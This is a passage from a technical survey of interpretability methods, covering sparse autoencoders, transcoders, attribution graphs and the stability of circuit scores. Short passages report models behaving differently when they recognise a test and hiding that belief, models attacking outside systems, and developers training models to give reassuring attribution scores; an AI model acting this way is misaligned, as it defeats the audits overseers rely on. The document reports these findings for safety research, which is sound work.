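An accurate score for a head or neuron can still be hard to interpret, because heads and neurons often have several unrelated functions. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If it gets a high score on an input, we can't tell from the score which function mattered.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. If this is right, the natural units are directions in activation space, and researchers train auxiliary networks to find them.

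A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation a as

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed vector the SAE has learned, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current prompt. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so nearly all the fᵢ are zero at any one position.

SAE features describe what an activation contains. To trace how a feature in layer 3 affects one in layer 8, we still have to go through the nonlinear MLP layers in between. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer, using a few active features to predict the layer's output from its input. Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

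| Auxiliary network | Reads | Reconstructs | MLP layers between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | one activation | the same activation | remain |
| Transcoder | one MLP layer's input | that layer's output | replaced |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the residual stream at one layer | that MLP layer's output and all later ones | replaced, with fewer steps between features |

### Sparse feature circuits

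In 2024, Marks and colleagues applied attribution to SAE features. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so they wrote the activation as

a = Σ fᵢdᵢ + ε

and treated the reconstruction error ε as a component of its own, called an error node. Because ε stays in the sum, the model's output doesn't change when we rewrite its activations this way.

With attribution patching, the scores are

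feature i: (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) × (∇M(a) · dᵢ)

error node: (ε′ − ε) · ∇M(a)

The changes in the features and in ε add up to δ, so these scores add up to ∇M(a) · δ, the ordinary attribution patching score of the whole activation. If that score is −1.0, one feature might get −0.9, another +0.2 and the error node −0.3. Using features therefore divides the estimate into more meaningful parts but doesn't make it more accurate. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients to improve the estimate.

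Nobody can interpret an error node, but the model may depend on it. When Marks and colleagues left out the error nodes of the residual stream, their circuits became much less faithful. The features were still useful. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues took a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and removed most of this bias by ablating the features that a human judged to be about gender.

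### Circuit tracing step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a method that avoids gradient estimates between features. They developed it at the AI company Anthropic, on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has five steps:

1. Train a CLT to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers. This happens once per model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every attention weight and every scaling factor used in normalisation, and hold them constant from here on.
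3. Replace each MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction, and add an error term for whatever the CLT missed at that layer and position.
4. Compute how much each token, active feature and error term contributes to each later active feature and to the likeliest output tokens. This gives the attribution graph.
5. Prune the graph to the parts with the most influence on the output.

The error terms make the altered model's activations and logits match the original's exactly, but only on the prompt used to build it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the altered model a local replacement model.

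Everything between two features is now linear. The residual stream adds vectors, attention moves them between positions with fixed weights, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is therefore

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the source's activity. The weight w adds up every route from the vectors that s writes to the direction that t reads, both along the residual stream and through the attention heads. Apart from a constant, the contributions add up exactly to the target's input. The only nonlinearity left is a threshold inside each feature. If the input is above the threshold, the feature's activity equals the input, and otherwise it is zero.

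EAP estimates how much each edge affects the final metric, so one backward pass from the metric covers all edges. An attribution graph also shows what makes each feature active, which takes a separate backward pass from every active feature. With about a hundred active features per position, a 20-token prompt needs around 2,000 backward passes. To save compute, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes work backwards from the output and run passes only from the most influential features.

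The method also needs no contrasting prompt. The formula multiplies the weight by the feature's whole activity, which amounts to comparing the feature with zero. The graph therefore includes features that a contrasting prompt would cancel out, such as one that detects a maths problem.

### A graph with three features

One prompt Ameisen and colleagues studied was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball". The graph below uses invented numbers and only three features. Each row lists the contributions to one target.

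| Target | "Jordan" token | "sport" token | Jordan feature | Sport feature | Basketball feature | Error terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan feature | 4 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 4 |
| Sport feature | 0 | 2 | – | – | – | 0 | 2 |
| Basketball feature | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Logit of "basketball" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The Jordan feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on the basketball feature, so it contributes 2. It also contributes 1 directly to the logit.

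To measure a node's influence over all routes, we divide each row's contributions by the row's total. The Jordan feature supplies 1/5 of the logit directly. It also supplies half of the basketball feature, which supplies 3/5 of the logit. Its influence is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The sport feature's influence is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. For a full graph, let P be the matrix of these shares, calculated from absolute values. The influence over routes of every length is

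P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

Because of the absolute values, a feature that lowers the logit counts as influential too.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. One is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the tokens rather than to error terms. In the example, the tokens' influence is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and the error terms' is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35, so the replacement score is 0.65.

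The completeness score is the average share of each target's input that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight for influential targets. The logit has a weight of 1 and the features have their influences as weights:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.15 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.15) = 0.84

Completeness gives partial credit, so a feature counts as mostly complete when most of its input is explained, even if every path to it starts partly from errors further back.

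Pruning lowers both scores because whatever we remove counts as error. Without the sport feature, the replacement score in the example falls to 0.50 and completeness to 0.76. In real graphs, the default settings reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500. For one acronym prompt, they left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

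The contributions are exact, but they don't measure the effect of removing a feature. If we set the Jordan feature to zero, the input to the basketball feature falls from 4 to 2. With the same edges, the effect on the logit depends on the basketball feature's threshold. If the threshold is 1, the feature's activity also falls to 2, and the logit falls by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If the threshold is 3, the feature switches off, and the logit falls by 1 + 3 = 4.

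### What the scores and costs are in practice

On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total of 10 million features, scored 0.37 and 0.78. The CLT's advantage is in tracing whole routes from tokens to output, partly because its routes are shorter. On another prompt, the average route had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the separate transcoders.

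*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open-source library for training CLTs and reported replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These models are small and the prompts differ from Anthropic's, so the higher scores don't show that the library trains better CLTs.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | GPU-hours (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
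| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 million | 0.3 billion | 136 (measured) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 (estimated) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 (estimated) |

The first row comes from Draye and colleagues, who trained for 17 hours on eight GPUs. The other two are estimates by Ameisen and colleagues. By their figures, training a CLT for Gemma-2-9B takes about as much compute as 47,000 exact sweeps over the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, each on one short prompt. Training a CLT is worthwhile only if many people will study the model, or if the features reveal something that scores for heads and neurons can't.

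### Where the error went

Without the error terms and frozen attention, a CLT is a rather poor copy of the model. On prompts that the 18-layer model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the largest CLT's most likely next token matched the model's only half the time. With the error terms, the outputs match exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the CLT and the model compute the answer in the same way.

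Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, because it can no longer scale down a large change.

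The results look better in a second test, where they ablated every feature in the graph over 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. But they kept attention frozen and blocked some knock-on effects. They acknowledge that under those conditions, direct effects between features agree with the graph almost automatically, so only the indirect effects really test it.

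The interventions in their case studies are also lenient tests. The researchers often had to reverse a feature, or push it to several times its normal strength in the opposite direction, before the output changed much. They chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The results support the claim that a feature matters in roughly the way the graph shows, but they provide little evidence about whether the edge weights are accurate.

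A CLT can also hide steps that the original model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over many layers. The CLT replaced a chain of seven Copenhagen features with features in layer 1. Its graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model builds up the answer over those layers.

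Some prompts fall outside what the CLT has learned. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues had written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its cause. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature may matter because something has switched it off.

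Training larger CLTs reduces reconstruction error but also makes features more specific. The researchers looked for a feature that was active on all twelve prompts they had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but there was none. One concept's contribution is therefore spread over several features, which researchers have to group by hand. Training a CLT directly for a high replacement score doesn't seem to be an easy solution either, since Draye and colleagues found that it gave unstable and noisy results.

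### Explaining where a head attends

Frozen attention is the most serious omission. Consider this prompt:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

The model continues with "Sally", and the attribution graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". But the graph omits the interesting step, in which a head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the "B" to the token beside 1945 without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

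They suggested a remedy that Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic developed later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's attention score for two positions is the product of a query from one and a key from the other. If we write both positions as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ × kⱼ × wᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the activities of features at the query and key positions, and wᵢⱼ depends on the head's weights. With invented numbers for the second "Aunt" and the earlier "Sally", the pairs might be:

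| Feature at the second "Aunt" | Feature at "Sally" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| the word "Aunt" (2) | comes after "Aunt" (3) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 |
| the word "Aunt" (2) | a first name (1) | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| sadness (1) | comes after "Aunt" (3) | 1 × 3 × −0.1 = −0.3 |
| sadness (1) | a first name (1) | 0 |

The score is 2.9, and nearly all of it comes from the first pair, which is the missing explanation. This attribution is exact for the score, apart from reconstruction error, but not for the attention weight. Because of the softmax, the weight also depends on the scores of all other positions, so a position with a score of 2.9 might receive most of the attention or hardly any.

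The number of pairs is the main practical difficulty. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions, and several heads may be involved. Smaller dictionaries would help. In the blog post *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained separate transcoders for queries and keys in GPT-2 with only 10 to 20 active features per token, which leaves 100 to 400 pairs. CLT-Forge still freezes attention, and its developers list attention attribution as an important next step.

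### Are transcoders better than neurons?

Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLTs with the model's strongly active neurons and found the neurons clearly worse by every measure. Neurons did better in later work by Arora and colleagues, who traced circuits through individual neurons with RelP and found that a few hundred were enough to reproduce a behaviour.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) offered an explanation in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activity, with the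 higher figures in the larger models. They also made up at least 38% of attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

The researchers then made the MLP layers sparse by keeping only the 50 or so strongest neuron activations in each layer, and compared these sparse layers with transcoders.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching the model's output probabilities | neurons better, after training a small correction |
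| Reconstructing the MLP output | transcoders better |
| Classifying text from a few units | neurons equal or better for all eight transcoders |
| Unit that responds to one specific two-word phrase | found for 76% of phrases with transcoders, almost none with neurons |
| Replacement score at practical sizes | Gemma Scope transcoders better, another common type not |
| Interpretability | similar for the strongest activations, transcoders better for weaker ones |

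The first result depends on the correction, a linear map that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained partly to match the output probabilities. Without it, the sparse neurons did badly. Transcoders are usually trained only on reconstruction, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the correction's training target.

They also claim that only neuron features recur when someone retrains the transcoder from a different random start, but in their largest dictionary, with about a million features, roughly half of the 22,000 features that recurred were not neuron features. Neuron features were still far more likely to recur, at about 91% compared with about 1% for the others. That low rate is a good reason to distrust an explanation that depends on a single non-neuron feature from one training run.

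In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, made a broader case for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to publish. He says most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded into neighbouring ones. One neuron that detected "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

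These estimates are far more favourable than that of a 2023 project Cammarata started at OpenAI, which found fewer than 2% of neurons interpretable. The change is probably due partly to better models and tools and partly to how "interpretable" is defined. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that weak activations matter, because neurons were harder to interpret than transcoder features at those activations.

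In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add that people can describe most neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. In one reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises the work and cites its finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. But the blogger also points out that interpretability was supposed to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. An average loss over ordinary text is weak evidence about those situations, because a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on the activations that seem safe to remove.

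Using neurons for attribution requires no training and leaves no reconstruction error. If we keep all of them, the replacement score is 1. But attribution must again pass through the MLP's nonlinearity, so contributions between neurons are no longer exact, and researchers must estimate them with a rule such as RelP's.

### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers divide up the model's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. It writes the weights as a sum of parts and trains the parts so that only a few are necessary on any one input. Training therefore has to determine, at every step, which parts the current input needs. Removing each part in turn would take too many runs, so APD uses a gradient estimate:

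effect of part c ≈ ∇f(weights) · (weights in part c)

where f is the model's output. This is attribution patching with weights in place of activations, and flat slopes mislead it in the same way. The damage is greater here, because the scores decide what the method learns.

Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which replaces the gradient scores with small networks trained to predict how important each part is on the current input, from 0 to 1. They test these predictions by scaling the parts down at random. A part with a predicted importance of 0.2 can be scaled to any strength from 0.2 to 1, and if the output changes, training raises the prediction. The method is closer to a learned mask than to a gradient method. The experiments in both papers used small models, so they provide little evidence about how well either method would work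 on a large one.

### What researchers have learned from the graphs

Attribution graphs have been most convincing where researchers could check the features thoroughly. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit on one route and the answer's approximate size on others, then combines them into 95. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit, as the graph predicts. Even here, they had mislabelled some features when they looked only at examples of ordinary text.

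Their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a mechanism behind some hallucinations. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights the study's finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Anthropic has since released its tools as an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, which computes graphs for models with trained transcoders and lets users test the graphs by changing features. According to Draye and colleagues, there are still few published uses of CLTs outside Anthropic.

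### Why two laboratories changed course

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that they were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own, and that the approximation error of learned dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". They also cited self-repair, which makes it hard to get clean results from interventions, and the growing importance of tool-using agents and long chains of reasoning.

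They mainly argued that researchers should judge methods by whether they help with a concrete task. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. When they tested SAEs on tasks, the results were often poor. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly did not.

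Nanda and colleagues also pointed to an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction linked to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this much simpler method. They still recommend SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for, and they don't argue that all work on full reverse-engineering should stop.

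Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while the need for practical tools has become more urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. The company also has to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking outside computer systems, which often requires knowing what a model was representing internally when it acted.

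Anthropic now relies more on several tools, including the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey cautions that such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The descriptions also don't show which components produced an activation or how much it affected the answer, which is what attribution is meant to measure.

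## Do attribution scores hold up under new prompts, samples and sanity checks?

Circuits change noticeably when researchers draw a new sample of prompts, and some stop working when the wording changes. Better estimators remove part of this instability, but the rest seems to come from real differences in how models handle different prompts, so improving the scores can't remove it.

### Maps that ignore the model

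The best-known sanity check comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Maps that explain what the network has learned should change, because randomizing the weights destroys what it learned. Plain gradients passed this test, but guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals in the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps when the higher layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the classes.

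Attribution patching could fail in a similar way because it multiplies the gradient by δ, the change in the activation. Randomising only the layers after a component leaves its δ unchanged, so a head whose output changes a hundred times as much as another's will tend to keep the higher score. This test would show how much of a ranking comes from δ alone.

Researchers can also check scores for internal components more directly by comparing them with the exact effects measured by patching. RelP changes the backward pass, as guided backpropagation does, but its scores agree closely with patching on IOI, which shows that they depend on the model.

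### Maps made to order

Other researchers showed that they could change a map without changing the classification. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) did this with tiny changes to the image. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) chose a target map and adjusted the image until the method produced it. This is possible because a small change to the input can change the gradient sharply while barely changing the output. For example, the output a + 0.01·sin(1000a) never differs from a by more than 0.01, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed the model instead, fine-tuning classifiers until their maps highlighted irrelevant regions, with little loss of accuracy.

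Similar tricks work on internal components. Suppose two components always carry the same value, 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and the metric is M = a₁. If someone changes the weights so that M = 6a₁ − 5a₂, the model gives the same answer to every prompt, but the scores change:

| Patch | M = a₁ | M = 6a₁ − 5a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First component alone | −1 | −6 |
| Second component alone | 0 | +5 |
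| Both | −1 | −1 |

These are the exact effects, and attribution patching gives the same numbers because M is linear, so a more accurate estimator would not help. The scores are correct for the altered model but are a misleading guide to the model's ordinary behaviour. Patching both components together avoids the problem.

Freiesleben and König reply that adversarial examples are unlike ordinary use. This is a good reason not to dismiss attribution in everyday research, but it is a weaker defense in a safety audit if the developer has something to hide. It also fails if a developer trains a model to have reassuring attribution scores, because training then searches for weights like those in the example.

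### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it had tested a large number of locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the random-network test to interpretability in general. Researchers run their whole analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies, then calculate

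p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 8/101, or 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies can be enough to get below the threshold, since p is 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them match.

The paper's experiments are on probes, which are small classifiers used to read information from activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, which a probe can use.

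The test makes more sense for claims about what a circuit does, such as a claim that certain heads find the indirect object, than for attribution scores. The paper suggests using the correlation between attribution scores and actual intervention effects as one statistic. However, patching a head in a random network also has a real effect on the logits, and a good estimator should predict it, so a high correlation in random copies would be a success rather than a false discovery.

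*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More data reduces estimation error but can't resolve non-identifiability. In the OR case, for example, a circuit with only the first component may be as faithful as one with only the second, however many prompts we use.

### How much scores vary between prompts

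Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge scores vary between prompts. They computed exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the estimator adds to the variation already present in the exact effects.

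Average scores can still be useful when scores vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean. If it is one and a half times the mean, the standard error is 15%. These errors matter most near the cut-off for a circuit, where many edges may have similar scores and a small error can change which ones are included.

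They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using altered data sets for three tasks. They measured the Jaccard overlap between circuits (the share of edges in either circuit that are in both). Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Change to the data | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
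| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data sets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording. But this kind of resample leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so its averages are noisier. The researchers also did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, so the rows cover different tasks.

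Changing the settings had even larger effects. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, averaging the gradients from the two prompts gave a nine-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the most typical circuit, which had six edges. But all the circuits in this comparison were tiny and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of the prompts. Their disagreement is therefore better evidence that the circuits were too small than that the mechanism is unstable.

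Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The test is practical for EAP-IG because researchers can score each prompt once and resample the stored scores. The overlap counts all edges equally, so a circuit can fail the test even if its main edges stay the same and only minor ones change.

### Noise that a better estimator removes

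Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the instability to EAP-IG's use of the average gradient along the path. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the edge's activation during that step:

score = Σₖ ∂M/∂a(at step k) × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

This is the path integral that EAP-IG only approximates. For the edge in the earlier example, whose activation changes only in the second half of the path, CEAP gives −0.5 and EAP-IG gives −1.25. Both methods give −1 to a second edge with a constant gradient of 1 and an activation that falls steadily by 1, so EAP-IG ranks the first edge higher and CEAP ranks the second higher. If the metric is the sum of the two edges' contributions, CEAP's order is correct. Wu and colleagues proved that this holds for any such sum.

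One stability test compared circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000. It covered three tasks and four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness and about the same compute. Part of the instability under resampling therefore comes from the estimator.

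They also found that some of the apparent instability comes from how researchers measure faithfulness, which is the circuit's response divided by the full model's. If switching from the contrasting prompt to the original raises the metric by 0.50 in the full model and 0.60 in the circuit, faithfulness is 1.2. If the rises are 0.01 and 0.11, the gap is still 0.10 but faithfulness is 11. For one subject–verb prompt, a circuit of 31 edges was off by 0.27 on this scale, and larger circuits were off by as much as 80. Across prompts, extreme values occurred mostly where the full model's response was close to zero. The absolute gap tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the extreme values don't mean the circuit had failed. Reporting the absolute gap as well would prevent this misreading.

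### Differences that remain

Even with the better estimator, different sentence templates gave different circuits. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but very little between them. Random noise in the scores would not group the circuits by template.

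The difference can reverse the effect of an intervention. In one case, patching a circuit found on one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another made it favour singular verbs instead. The study also tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained to use few connections, in the hope that these would reuse one circuit for all templates. Circuit overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, by a comparable amount on one of the two coding tasks.

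Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a broader test in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and ran them on GPT-2 small and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For example, some IOI variants have three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit, kept 5% of the edges, and tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task.

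A transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the difference expected from the choice of test prompts alone.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Fails in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding ("The key is in box D … Box D contains the") | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
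| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 86 one-way results are weak evidence of different mechanisms, because one circuit in the pair may be poor. On entity binding prompts with three boxes in Qwen, the circuit found with three boxes had a faithfulness of 0.41, while the circuit found with eight boxes reached 1.55. The threshold also doesn't account for noise from the choice of 600 prompts used to find each circuit, so some narrow failures may be due to chance.

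The seven pairs that fail in both directions are more convincing. Three of them come from switching names to letters in IOI, one in each of the three models. Rai and colleagues repeated this comparison in GPT-2 small with exact edge ablation. The circuit found with names scored 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the circuit found with letters. In the other direction, the scores were 0.65 and 0.94. Estimation error can't explain this result, because exact ablation involves no estimation. However, the result may reflect the definition of the task as much as the model, since choosing between "X" and "Y" may not be the same task as choosing between two names.

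Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data overlapped by 0.58, which shows how much circuits vary when the task stays the same. Two random sets of the same size would overlap by 0.03. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both. An overlap of 0.55 is close to ordinary sampling noise, so it is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

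Such comparisons are meaningless if a circuit fails on its own data, as EAP's often did. With 5% of the edges, 17 of 59 EAP circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the variant they came from, including four at or below zero. All 69 EAP-IG circuits scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. EAP's failures were concentrated in a few settings, including six of seven IOI variants in GPT-2 small and all seven entity-binding variants tested in Qwen. The EAP-GP study had found much more faithful EAP circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, with half as many edges, so EAP's performance must depend heavily on the set-up.

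### One circuit for two mechanisms

A faithful circuit can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B with an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The last row doesn't reveal that the circuit contains two mechanisms. Of its edges, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. A circuit for a single task could also combine mechanisms unnoticed if the model handles some prompts differently from others.

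One remedy is to group the prompts before averaging their scores. Researchers score every edge for each prompt, compress each prompt's scores to 20 numbers, cluster the prompts, and find a circuit for each cluster. Scoring takes almost the same compute, but they have to store each prompt's scores separately, which means about a million numbers per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B.

For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, clustering mostly separated the two variants. The clusters' circuits showed a clear division of labour for four pairs, compared with only two for random groups. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering also inherits any errors in the scores, so a cluster is only a hypothesis about a mechanism.

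### Stable scores can be uninformative

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared how consistent circuits are across prompts with how specific they are to a task. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
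|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across samples but hardly specific to each task, largely because the same MLP layers appeared in most of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers. High overlap between samples is not enough to validate a method, because a method that always returned the same MLP layers would be perfectly consistent even if it ignored the prompt.

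Addition was an exception. When the researchers ablated only the components that addition didn't share with another task, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

The neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. This could be estimation noise, or the model may use different neurons for different names and numbers. Anthropic's study of addition found features that respond only to particular digits, so we should expect some variation of this kind. Comparing exact effects for the same neurons on several prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so switching to them did not solve the problem.

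### Tests and certificates for circuits

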